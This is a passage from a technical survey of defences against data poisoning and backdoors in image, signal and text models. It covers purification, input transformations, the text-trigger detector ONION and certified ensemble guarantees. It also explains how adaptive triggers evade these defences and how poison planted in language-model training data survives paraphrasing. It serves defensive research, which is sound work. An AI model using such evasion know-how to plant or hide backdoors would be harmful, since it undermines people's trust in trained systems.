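2. For each image, find the largest change that leaves the model's answer almost the same. Keep this "friendly noise" for the rest of training.
3. At every later step, add the friendly noise plus fresh random noise to each image.

In the second step, the defender solves

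$$\nu_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\nu\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x_i+\nu)\,\Vert\,f(x_i)\bigr)-\lambda\lVert\nu\rVert_2$$

The first term measures how much the noise ν changes the model's class probabilities, and the second rewards larger noise. No colour value may change by more than ζ, which is 16 in the main experiments. The noise ends up mostly in areas where the model's output is least sensitive. Friendly noise made with a small, old network also worked for ResNet-18, which saves computation.

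Against Witches' Brew, the full method cut attack success from 75% to 0% while lowering clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. In the same comparison, DP-SGD cut attack success to 5%, but its accuracy was only 75.70%. Plain random noise, drawn uniformly between −32 and 32, also cut attack success to 0%, with 91.61% accuracy. The optimised part may therefore add little, and a defender should try plain noise first.

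The method was less effective against other attacks. Against Bullseye Polytope, it left the attack success rate at 35% and reduced accuracy from 92.13% to 79.35%. Against Sleeper Agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 83.48% to 21.52%, compared with 69.75% for strong augmentation alone.

An attacker can tune the poison on a sample of the possible combinations of random noise and hope that it works on the rest. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman argue that adaptive attacks are impractical because an attacker would have to allow for every combination. When they tested tuning on a sample, Sleeper Agent's success rose to about 31%, which is hardly a failure. The error margins are eight to nine points, so the rise may be chance.

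### Denoising with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from many examples to remove noise from images, and it generates new images by removing noise in small steps. To purify a training image, the defender adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. The result keeps the original's broad shapes, while the fine detail comes from what the model has learned about ordinary images.

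Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, denoise the whole training set once with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, then train as usual. The only setting is the noise level σ. When the defender fine-tunes a pretrained network, the method reduces accuracy very little. At σ = 0.1, the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%.

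Training from scratch reduced accuracy more. At σ = 0.1, Witches' Brew's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. Raising σ to 0.25 lowered the attack's success rate to 3% and accuracy to 71.9%. Too little noise can make an attack more successful. When the limit applied to the total change in an image rather than to each colour value, denoising at σ = 0.1 raised Sleeper Agent's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5%.

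The paper also compares several defences on the same two attacks:

| Defence | Witches' Brew success | Clean accuracy | Sleeper Agent success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 | 4% | 76.0% | 5% | 74.8% |
| Run-off among 250 models | 10% | 70.2% | 12% | 68.6% |
| Friendly and random noise | 8% | 87.6% | 14% | 87.4% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.1 | 9% | 86.5% | 17% | 86.0% |

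According to the abstract, denoising reduces attack success the most and keeps the best accuracy. Against Bullseye Polytope, denoising had the lowest attack success, at 0%, but DP-SGD was slightly more accurate, at 93.9% compared with 93.5%. In the two tests in the table, friendly noise had slightly lower attack success and slightly higher accuracy than denoising.

Denoising does come with a certificate, obtained through randomized smoothing, in which many models vote, each trained on a freshly denoised copy of the data. If the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, no change to the training set smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can alter the answer, measured as Euclidean distance over all the pixels of all the images. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin trained 10,000 small models, which took 1.7 days on one GPU.

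Even if all 10,000 models agree, the certified distance at σ = 0.25 is about 0.8. Changing every colour value of a single image by 16 moves it by about 3.5, and the attacks altered 500 images, so the certificate does not cover even one altered image. Like DPA's certificate, it also does not extend to inputs with a trigger. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin acknowledge a very large gap between what they can prove and what attacks achieve, and suggest that either the proof is too conservative or current attacks are too weak.

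### Purifiers built for poisoned data

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, trained generative models specially for this task. One is a diffusion model that learns only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which makes it worse at inventing images but better at repairing them. The other is an energy-based model, a network *G* that gives natural-looking images a low score and unnatural ones a high score. It purifies an image by moving it towards a lower score in small, noisy steps:

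$$x\leftarrow x-\Delta\,\nabla G(x)+\sqrt{2\Delta}\;\xi$$

where Δ is the step size and ξ is fresh random noise. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image is closer to its clean original than to the poisoned version.

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replaced the many steps with one pass through a network. It divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, describes each cell by the nearest of 512 learned codes, and rebuilds the picture from the codes. A faint pattern that isn't in the codebook should be lost. During training, a second network tries to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, which keeps the results sharp. Both papers tested CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned:

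| Cleaning method | Witches' Brew success | Clean accuracy | Narcissus success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.84% | 43.95% | 94.89% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.00% | 1.78% | 92.94% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.93% | 1.64% | 90.99% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 92.98% | 1.39% | 92.92% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.80% | 1.64% | 94.61% |

Saving the images as JPEGs, which discards fine detail, worked almost as well as the generative models and took almost no time. The generative models did better than JPEG on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. With JPEG, the Narcissus attack still succeeded 18.89% of the time on average and 92.12% for the worst class. PureGen's diffusion model reduced these rates to 4.76% and 7.74%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.32% to 79.35%.

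All of these defences failed against stronger poison. When Narcissus altered every image in the target class by up to 16 per colour value, its success rate was 99.35% without a defence and 69–78% with either PureGen model. Alternating between the two models, with settings found by an extensive search, only reduced the rate to 53.79%.

On a TPU, purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 with the diffusion model, compared with about 3,690 to train the classifier. The defender needs to purify each dataset only once. Branch and colleagues report that their network is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that need hundreds of steps, although the version in the table has 300 million parameters.

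The paper's accuracy figures deserve some caution because it describes the rebuilt images as nearly lossless, even though each is encoded as 64 choices from 512 codes, which amount to 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original. The paper also tests only existing attacks, none designed to survive the codebook.

*ECLIPSE* (2024) addresses clean-label poison designed to ruin a model's overall accuracy. It enlarges a very small set of clean images, trains a diffusion model on them to denoise the training data, and adds a separate step to remove any poison that survives. The paper reports that the method outperformed ten other defences and resisted an adaptive attack.

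### When the label is wrong too

Cleaning the images is not enough against an attack like BadNets, which also changes their labels. If a purifier removes the bright trigger in the corner of a 7 labelled 8, the model still trains on a mislabelled 7.

*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) therefore corrects the labels as well, which requires identifying the poisoned images. It first trains a classifier on the untrusted data, so the classifier learns any backdoor. It then adds noise to each training image and removes it, repeats this for five rounds, and saves ten intermediate images from each round. The classifier labels all 50. A clean photograph of a bird should be labelled "bird" throughout, while one with the attacker's patch is labelled "airplane", as the attacker intended, until the patch has gone. An image is treated as suspicious if its second most common label appears at least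 five times, and as poisoned if all 50 labels agree with each other but differ from its original label.

The attacker's label stands out because many of the suspicious images carry it and their new labels vary widely. The method replaces these images with purified versions and relabels them, partly using a second classifier trained on the data cleaned so far. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it reduced the average success rate of eight attacks to 1.51%, with a clean accuracy of 93.35%.

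An attacker who knows the method could purify a triggered image in the same way and use whatever remains of the trigger. Zhou and colleagues tried this attack, which succeeded less than 5% of the time.

### What the defender has to trust

A purifier redraws every training image, so its own training data matter. When Zhou and colleagues trained the diffusion model on data that contained the BadNets trigger, the attack succeeded 99.76% of the time. The model had probably learned the patch as part of an ordinary picture and restored it. The same model still removed four other triggers. If no data source can be trusted, Zhou and colleagues recommend training the model on data from many different sources, so that it is unlikely to learn the attacker's trigger.

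Bhat and colleagues got better results with a poisoned purifier. They put Narcissus patterns in every class of its training data, and attack success stayed below 6% except for the energy-based model with the stronger poison, where it rose from 8.73% to 17.73%. These patterns are much fainter than a BadNets patch, which may be why the purifiers did not learn to redraw them.

| Method | What it needs beyond the untrusted training set |
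|---|---|
| Mixup, CutMix, MaxUp | Nothing |
| Friendly noise | Nothing, if the first five passes do not already teach the model the poison |
| Diffusion denoising | A diffusion model from a trustworthy source |
| PureGen | Similar images from elsewhere (70,000 from ImageNet for CIFAR-10) |
| PureVQ-GAN | Nothing in tests with 1% faint poison |
| *ECLIPSE* | A very small set of clean images |
| DataElixir | A diffusion model that has not learned the same trigger |

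PureVQ-GAN trains on the same poisoned images it later cleans. The DataElixir result suggests this would be risky if many of those images carried a visible patch.

Every method in the table also relies on code that can alter the training data. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that an augmentation library can plant a backdoor in a clean dataset. The simplest attack rotates some images by 45 degrees, as ordinary augmentation might, and labels them all as class 0. On CIFAR-10, the trained model classified every rotated test image as class 0. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.66%, compared with 94.43% without the attack.

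Two other versions of the attack do not change the labels. In one, a generative model that is supposed to produce extra training images sometimes produces an image of another class with a trigger on it. The attack is in the model's weights, so reading the code would not reveal it. The other uses AugMix, which combines several simple transformations with random mixing weights. The attacker chooses mixing weights that make the gradient of ordinary images resemble that of a backdoored batch. Every image and label then looks like normal AugMix output.

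Rance and colleagues suggest reading the code of external libraries and checking labels after augmentation. Checking labels is harder with CutMix, which is meant to change them. Defenders can also write simpler augmentations such as mixup and CutMix themselves, since each takes only a few lines of code.

### Triggers that survive

An augmentation removes a trigger only if it disturbs the feature the model has learned. If the trigger is a rotation or a blur, cutting a box out of the image leaves the rest rotated or blurred. Rance and colleagues therefore expect augmentation to be a weaker defence against such triggers.

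*Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) attacked classifiers of brain signals recorded from the scalp, which can be used, for instance, to control a wheelchair. These classifiers often learn from other people's recordings, which an attacker can publish for download. The trigger was a small pulse, repeated at regular intervals in every channel and starting at a random moment. The attacker also chose which recordings to poison, for example those that a clean model classified most confidently. The attacks succeeded on four datasets and three types of network, even when the defender used data augmentation. A pulse that repeats throughout a recording will survive any transformation that keeps a reasonably long stretch of the recording.

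For text, the counterpart of purification is to have a language model paraphrase the training documents. A paraphrase would probably drop a meaningless trigger such as "cf", but would keep poison that is part of the meaning. If a planted comment praises one company over its rival, as in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, a faithful paraphrase will keep the praise. The consensus method of Narang and colleagues replaces the original answers instead of rewording them, but it would still keep any poison that an attacker planted in every dataset.

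## Transforming inputs before the model sees them in use

A defender who downloads a finished model, or queries one over the internet, may have no training data to clean, but can still change each input before the model receives it. If the model contains a backdoor, the change is meant to alter the trigger enough that the model no longer responds to it, while keeping the rest of the input recognisable. Because the defender doesn't know which inputs carry a trigger, most of these methods transform every input, so ordinary inputs lose some detail too.

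A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a transformation works, because the model can avoid the attacker's label and still be wrong. Some papers therefore also report accuracy on triggered inputs, which is the share that the model labels correctly after the transformation.

### Rebuilding images with an autoencoder

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) puts an autoencoder in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The defender trains it to reproduce clean, unlabelled images as closely as possible, then passes every new input through it. The middle layer only has room for features that are common in the training images, so a handwritten digit comes out almost unchanged and an unfamiliar pattern comes out distorted.

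The trigger in this test was a whole image, a "4" printed in a computer font. The autoencoder cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 9.8% and clean accuracy from 97.77% to 95.41%.

Colour photographs are harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested an autoencoder against a 3 × 3 pixel trigger patch on CIFAR-10. It reduced attack success from 100% to 2.7%, but also reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 87.5%.

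### Flipping, shrinking and padding

Li and colleagues also found a defence that takes less computation. When they moved the patch two or three pixels from its position in the training images, the attack's success rate dropped from 100% to below 50%. A defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can move everything in the image. One way is to flip the image left to right. Another, called ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds a black border of random width on each side to restore the original size.

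Flipping cut the patch's success rate to 0.8% and lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. It did nothing against a symmetrical trigger, which still worked 98.8% of the time. Shrinking by four pixels cut the success rate to 1.5% for the patch and 4.8% for the symmetrical trigger, but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Shrinking by two pixels left the success rate at 15–24%.

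ShrinkPad can reduce accuracy far more than this. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, where it lowered clean accuracy from 88.41% to 57.99%. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues trained their models on randomly shifted crops, so the models had already learned to recognise displaced objects. Yu and colleagues also tested an attack that uses such transformations during training. ShrinkPad then lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 91.14% of the time because the model had also learned to recognise the displaced trigger.

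### Fine-tuning on the same transformations

A defender who can change the model's weights can teach it to tolerate the transformations without teaching it the trigger. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, did this in four steps:

1. Try 71 image transformations on three backdoored models, and discard any that lowers accuracy to 70% or less.
2. Keep the six that reduce attack success most. Three of them bend, shift or rotate the image. The other three are median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours.
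3. Apply all six to 10,000 clean, labelled images and fine-tune the model on the results for five passes.
4. Once the model is in use, apply a lighter set of three transformations to every input.

No single transformation was enough, as the best one reduced average attack success only from 98.8% to 58.3%. The 71 candidates included several kinds of image compression, one based on JPEG, but none of these were among the final six.

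The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success:

| Trigger | No defence | Six transformations, no fine-tuning | Six, with fine-tuning | Three, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 98.5% | 61.0% / 42.0% | 79.0% / 20.5% | 81.0% / 18.0% |
| Corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% / 99.0% | 64.5% / 13.5% | 80.5% / 8.0% | 82.5% / 8.0% |
| Watermark, celebrity faces | 96.0% / 100% | 40.0% / 36.0% | 84.0% / 1.0% | 91.0% / 1.0% |

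Without fine-tuning, the six transformations make the model fail on most faces. It learned from sharp, upright photographs, and a filtered and rotated face looks unlike any of them, even if a person could still recognise it. Fine-tuning trains the model on distorted images with their correct labels, so it learns to use the features that survive. Fine-tuning cannot restore detail that the filters destroyed, which is one reason accuracy stays five to nine points below the original even with the lighter set.

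Fine-tuning also weakens the backdoor, since none of the clean images links the trigger to the attacker's label. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable. It stopped the watermark trigger completely, but a coloured square on the same faces still worked every time.

Across eight attacks, the full method cut average attack success from 95.4% to 5.3% but also lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. ShrinkPad left attack success at 50.2% with about the same accuracy.

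### Finding and repainting the trigger

If the trigger covers only part of the image, the defender can try to remove that part and leave the rest alone. *Februus*, a system by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), works as follows:

1. Classify the input and compute a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the answer.
2. Cover every region above a chosen threshold with a grey box.
3. Fill the gap with a generative network that infers the missing part from its surroundings.
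4. Classify the repainted image.

The heatmap comes from the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a set of feature maps $a_i$, each recording where in the image some feature appears:

$$H=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i a_i\Bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to map $a_i$. A backdoor makes the trigger outweigh everything else in the image, so the trigger shows up strongly on the heatmap.

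On a clean input, the same procedure removes part of the real object, which can lower accuracy by as much as 10% without repainting. Doan and colleagues trained the generative network on unlabelled clean images with random boxes cut out, and chose the largest removal area that lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

Their triggers look like physical objects, although the researchers added them digitally:

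| Task | Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | Post-it note | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | Flower | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | Flag badge or tattoo | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The whole process took at most 30 milliseconds per image. A trigger that covered a quarter of a traffic sign succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but repainting such a large area reduced accuracy to 80.61%. Against a backdoor that works only on certain people's faces, attack success fell from 97.95% to 15.24%.

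Februus needs the model's gradients, which an online service rarely provides. BDMAE, the method in *Mask and Restore* (2023), finds and repaints suspicious regions of the image without access to the model's internals. Both methods depend on the trigger being confined to one area of the image. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of BDMAE on CIFAR-10. BDMAE cut the success rate of a small patch trigger from 99.98% to 1.12%, but it cut the rate for a pattern blended over the whole image only from 99.96% to 99.88%.

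### Blurring and redrawing

Shi and colleagues designed their own method, ZIP, for triggers of any shape. It blurs the input by averaging small blocks of pixels, then has a pretrained diffusion model restore the detail. At each denoising step, ZIP replaces the coarse structure of the emerging picture with that of the blurred input, so the model invents only the fine detail. The formula behind this splits any image *x* into two parts:

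$$x=A^{\dagger}A\,x+(I-A^{\dagger}A)\,x$$

*A* averages the blocks and $A^{\dagger}$ enlarges the result to the original size, so the first part is the blurred image and the second is the detail that blurring removes. If the attacker added a trigger *p*, the redrawn image still contains approximately $A^{\dagger}Ap$, the blurred trigger. The defence works only if the blurred trigger is too weak to activate the backdoor.

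Suppose the trigger is random noise spread over a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels. Averaging blocks of *n* × *n* pixels reduces independent noise to 1/*n* of its strength, because the bright and dark values partly cancel. It also leaves fewer blocks to describe the object. The first two columns of figures follow from this calculation, and the others are from tests by Shi and colleagues on photographs in ten classes:

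| Block size | Noise left | Blocks across the photograph | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 256 | 99.85% | 86.14% | 10.19% |
| 2 × 2 | 50% | 128 | 26.11% | 84.05% | 63.46% |
| 4 × 4 | 25% | 64 | 8.35% | 81.42% | 78.36% |
| 8 × 8 | 12.5% | 32 | 7.69% | 71.03% | 67.13% |

Increasing the block size from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 stops most of the remaining attacks and lowers clean accuracy by less than three points. Increasing it to 8 × 8 lowers clean accuracy by another ten points and stops almost no additional attacks, so 4 × 4 is the best of the three sizes. Removing the colour instead of blurring left attack success at 99.40%.

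ZIP's redrawing step recovers most of the clean accuracy lost to blurring. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks, blurring alone cut clean accuracy from 82.62% to 51.98%, while ZIP cut it only to 77.23%. Attack success fell from 99.56% to 8.64% with blurring alone and to 5.87% with ZIP.

### Results for different kinds of trigger

Yu and colleagues' method, SemPurify, gives the generative model more guidance. A separate image-tagging model, which the defender must trust, first lists what is in the picture, such as "church, tower, sky". SemPurify then blurs the picture, and a text-to-image model redraws it from the blurred version, the tags and the tagging model's internal features.

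Yu and colleagues compared it with five other methods on CIFAR-10. The "prepared patch" is the attack that uses transformations during training. The middle columns give attack success, and the last two give averages over the five attacks:

| Method | Patch | Prepared patch | Noise overlay | Cartoon overlay | Warping | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
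| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.62% | 99.84% | 89.36% | 10.08% |
| ShrinkPad | 2.85% | 91.14% | 0.56% | 1.57% | 13.22% | 65.30% | 43.48% |
| BDMAE | 0.66% | 16.14% | 30.51% | 97.00% | 57.27% | 88.27% | 45.92% |
| ZIP | 0.90% | 0.80% | 1.60% | 1.23% | 9.12% | 75.66% | 71.71% |
| DataElixir | 0.96% | 1.02% | 0.97% | 0.89% | 2.77% | 88.57% | 68.94% |
| SampDetox | 1.04% | 1.06% | 0.72% | 1.19% | 0.51% | 78.13% | 74.45% |
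| SemPurify | 0.90% | 0.11% | 1.17% | 2.37% | 1.41% | 86.29% | 85.00% |

SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image and stronger noise where it suspects a visible trigger, then denoises it. DataElixir, applied here to inputs instead of training data, purifies only the ones it considers suspicious. This preserves accuracy on clean inputs, but a trigger it misses reaches the model unchanged. On larger photographs, the noise-overlay attack succeeded 96.66% of the time against DataElixir and 97.71% against SampDetox, compared with 0.28% against SemPurify.

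SemPurify has the best overall results, though its designers ran the comparison and used only existing attacks. It is less suitable for traffic signs, where it lowered average clean accuracy from 98.08% to 90.81%. It took about half a second per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.2 seconds for BDMAE, one second for ZIP and 15 seconds for DataElixir.

Purification has had mixed results on other kinds of model. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, SemPurify cut attack success from over 98% to 0.2% on one dataset and 3.2% on another. But *BadToken* (2025) reports that ZIP only partly protected a language model that accepts images, because the purified pictures often kept enough of the trigger for the attack to work, especially when the trigger was a patch.

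### Removing odd words and paraphrasing

A trigger such as "cf" makes a sentence less natural. ONION, a defence by Qi and others, uses this to find it. As *MSDT* (2022) explains, ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to measure a sentence's perplexity, which is high when the wording is unexpected. It then deletes each word in turn and measures again. The suspicion score of word *i* is

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

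where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full sentence and $p_i$ the perplexity without that word. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold, usually between −100 and 0.

Suppose "a quietly cf moving film" has a perplexity of 600, which falls to 150 without "cf" and rises to 640 without "moving". The score is 450 for "cf" and −40 for "moving". A threshold of 0 removes only "cf", while a threshold of −100 also removes "moving", the word that shows the review is positive. Like a stronger blur, a lower threshold catches more triggers but destroys more of the content. *WeDef* (2022) sets the threshold for its tests using correctly labelled examples, which a defender may not have.

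ONION is weak against inputs that contain several trigger words. According to *UOR* (2023), deleting one of them may hardly lower the perplexity because the others remain. ONION also misses triggers that consist of a grammatical structure, since no single word is out of place. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) tested two defences that work on whole sentences, and the one that targets grammatical triggers was more effective.

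Paraphrasing each input can remove unusual grammar as well as odd words, but it leaves a trigger that is part of the input's meaning, as paraphrasing training documents does.

### Attackers who expect the transformation

None of these methods gives a certificate, because a proof would have to cover every trigger the attacker might have planted, and a trigger can have any size, shape or position. For example, if the defender flips every image, an attacker can add the trigger's mirror image, which the flip turns back into the original. Blurring can miss a smooth trigger, because averaging neighbouring pixels barely changes it. Shi and colleagues proved a limit on the error in ZIP's redrawn image, but that limit doesn't establish how a backdoored model will respond to the blurred trigger that remains. Randomized smoothing of the inputs can give a certificate, at least for small triggers.

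Making the transformation random does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained backdoors on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped and shrunk, and these attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time against both defences. Qiu and colleagues argue that randomness makes their defence hard to evade, and suggest switching at random between several sets of transformations. Li and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since they did not need to predict which transformation the defender would apply.

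Defenders do better with a kind of transformation that the attacker did not prepare for. The prepared patch defeated ShrinkPad but succeeded less than 1% of the time against ZIP on CIFAR-10. This helps only while the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus against attackers who know how it works and train the model to hide the trigger from the heatmap. The better the model hid the trigger, the less often the attack succeeded and the less accurate the model became. Its average confidence also fell below 20%, which would warn a defender. These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's designers.

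Physical triggers are a particular problem for defences that flip or shrink the input. A camera records an object at varying distances and angles, so an attacker has good reason to train the backdoor on shifted and resized triggers. When Li and colleagues photographed printed images, the backdoor trained this way worked but the ordinary one did not. Februus is better suited to physical triggers because it searches the whole image for the trigger.

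The hardest triggers to remove are natural parts of the scene, such as a green car or a particular pair of glasses. Qiu and colleagues exclude these triggers from the scope of their defence because nothing about them is abnormal. A generative model that restores a photograph faithfully will also restore any such trigger in it.

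## Guarantees that cover the poison and the trigger together

Unlike the input transformations above, DPA gives a certificate for each prediction. When the input carries a trigger, the certificate proves that the poison did not change the ensemble's answer to that exact input, but not that the ensemble would give the same answer without the trigger.

Let $D$ be the clean training data, $\tilde D$ the poisoned data, $x$ an ordinary input and $\tilde x$ the same input with the trigger added. Write $A(D,x)$ for the answer to $x$ after training on $D$. A DPA certificate for the triggered input guarantees that

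$$A(\tilde D,\tilde x)=A(D,\tilde x)$$

whereas a defender who fears backdoors wants

$$A(\tilde D,\tilde x)=A(D,x)$$

The two differ when the trigger would mislead even a clean model. A sticker may cover the part of a road sign that matters, or the attacker may have picked a pattern that fools most image classifiers. The clean base models then vote almost unanimously for the wrong class, and the wrong answer gets a large certificate.

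*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested an attack that put an 8 × 8 pixel patch on 0.2% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs from two classes. Without a defence, the attack worked on 95.54% of triggered test images. With DPA, 6.21% of triggered images got a wrong answer that was certified against at least as much poison as the attacker had used, although the ensemble had classified the same images correctly without the patch. The certificates guarantee that the poison did not change these answers, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same errors.

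If clean models ignore the trigger, the DPA certificate is enough. Otherwise, the defender also needs a limit on the trigger's effect.

### Smoothing the input

The most common way to get such a limit is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise on every pixel, and takes a vote among the predicted labels.

If the attacker changes the input slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new versions look much alike, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose a class wins a share *p* of the votes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker moves the input by a distance Δ. The class then keeps a share of at least

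$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The distance Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With *p* = 95% and σ = 0.5, the share stays above 87% at Δ = 0.25 and above half for any Δ up to about 0.82.

More noise extends this distance but hides more of the image, so the model has to be trained on noisy images. Input smoothing alone does not protect against poison.

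### Noise on the training images

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, applied smoothing to the training set. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, train a model on the result, repeat this 1,000 times with fresh noise, and take a vote. If the attacker has added a pattern of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ to *r* training images, the prediction is safe as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

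where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are bounds on the vote shares of the top two classes. On CIFAR-10, where σ was 0.2, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models covers only about 24 images with a pattern of size 0.1.

*RAB* has the same gap as DPA, although its title describes it as provably robust against backdoor attacks. Its certificate compares what models trained with and without the pattern predict for the same triggered input. The comparison dataset also keeps the attacker's wrong labels, so the certificate doesn't cover label flipping.

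Each model adds fixed noise to the input so that test images resemble the noisy training images. A hash of the model file determines the noise. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding this noise raised certified accuracy from about 20% to about 80% for very small patterns.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers changes to both the training data and the input, but it requires independent random noise on the input, which Weber and colleagues avoided because it weakens the bound. If the noise were equal everywhere, the triggered input would count as one more altered image.

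They tested the method on inputs for which the backdoor had worked against an ordinary model. The trigger was one pixel, four pixels or a faint pattern over the whole image, always of size 0.1:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Correct on triggered inputs | Certified accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
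| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

The models started from pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, which explains the low CIFAR-10 accuracy. Weber and colleagues also found a way to calculate the vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, without training any models. On a tabular spam dataset of 4,601 emails, this method certified 33–42% of the triggered inputs.

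### Random subsamples and flipped pixels

*RAB* measures a trigger by its distance. For black-and-white images or malware features, counting the values the attacker changed is more natural. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) did this by randomly changing training features, labels and the features of the test input. The calculation scaled badly, and the published results use only 100 training images. All of MNIST would have required a lookup table of about 8,000 terabytes.

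Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, made the idea practical by combining it with bagging:

1. Draw a small random sample of the training set.
2. Change each feature of the sampled examples to a random other value with a fixed probability.
3. Train a model on the result.
4. Change the test input at random in the same way and classify it.
5. Repeat with 1,000 models and count the votes.

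Most samples contain little or no poison, and the random changes partly hide whatever poison or trigger remains. The certificate guarantees that poison and trigger together cannot change the answer if the attacker alters at most *r* training examples, each in at most *s* features, and the test input in at most *s* features. One version counts the label as a feature. The certificate does not cover inserted or deleted examples.

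Suppose the defender flips each black-and-white pixel with 20% probability. A pixel keeps its value four times as often as it flips, so if the attacker changes one pixel, any given noisy image becomes at most four times as likely. For 16 changed pixels, the factor is 4<sup>16</sup>, or about four billion, so the method can certify almost nothing. It therefore suits triggers of only a few pixels.

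Against an attacker who may change one feature per image, Zhang and colleagues compared it with *RAB* on two-class versions of the image datasets:

| Data and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at lower budget | At higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0s and 1s, RAB | 100% | 0% at 1.5% poison | 0% at 3% |
| MNIST 0s and 1s, BagFlip | 99.5% | 95.8% at 1.5% | 91.9% at 3% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes, RAB | 73.3% | 0% at 0.1% | 0% at 0.2% |
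| CIFAR-10, two classes, BagFlip | 71.7% | 34.6% at 0.1% | 29.2% at 0.2% |

The certificates shrank almost to zero on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes and on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples. According to *PECAN*, these datasets can tolerate random changes to only about 5% of the features, which is too little noise for a useful proof, while MNIST can tolerate 20%. Training 1,000 MNIST models took about 16 hours on one GPU, and preparing the lookup table took another two hours on one processor core.

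### Partition votes that survive a trigger

PECAN, which uses no random noise, trains base models on separate partitions, as DPA does, and then applies an existing method to check each base model's answer. The base model votes if the method can prove that no trigger of the permitted kind would change its answer, and abstains otherwise.

Suppose $N_1$ base models provably vote for the leading class $y^*$, $N_2$ provably vote for the rival $y'$, and $N_3$ abstain. The certificate is

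$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-\mathbb 1[y^*>y']}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This is the DPA formula with every abstention counted as a vote for the rival, because the trigger might make all of those models vote that way. In the earlier example with 50 partitions, class 3 had 31 votes, class 1 had 12, and the other seven were scattered, so the DPA certificate was nine. If four supporters of class 3, four of class 1 and two of the others abstain, the PECAN certificate is (27 − 8 − 10 − 1) / 2 = 4. The prediction stays the same under any four insertions or deletions combined with any permitted trigger.

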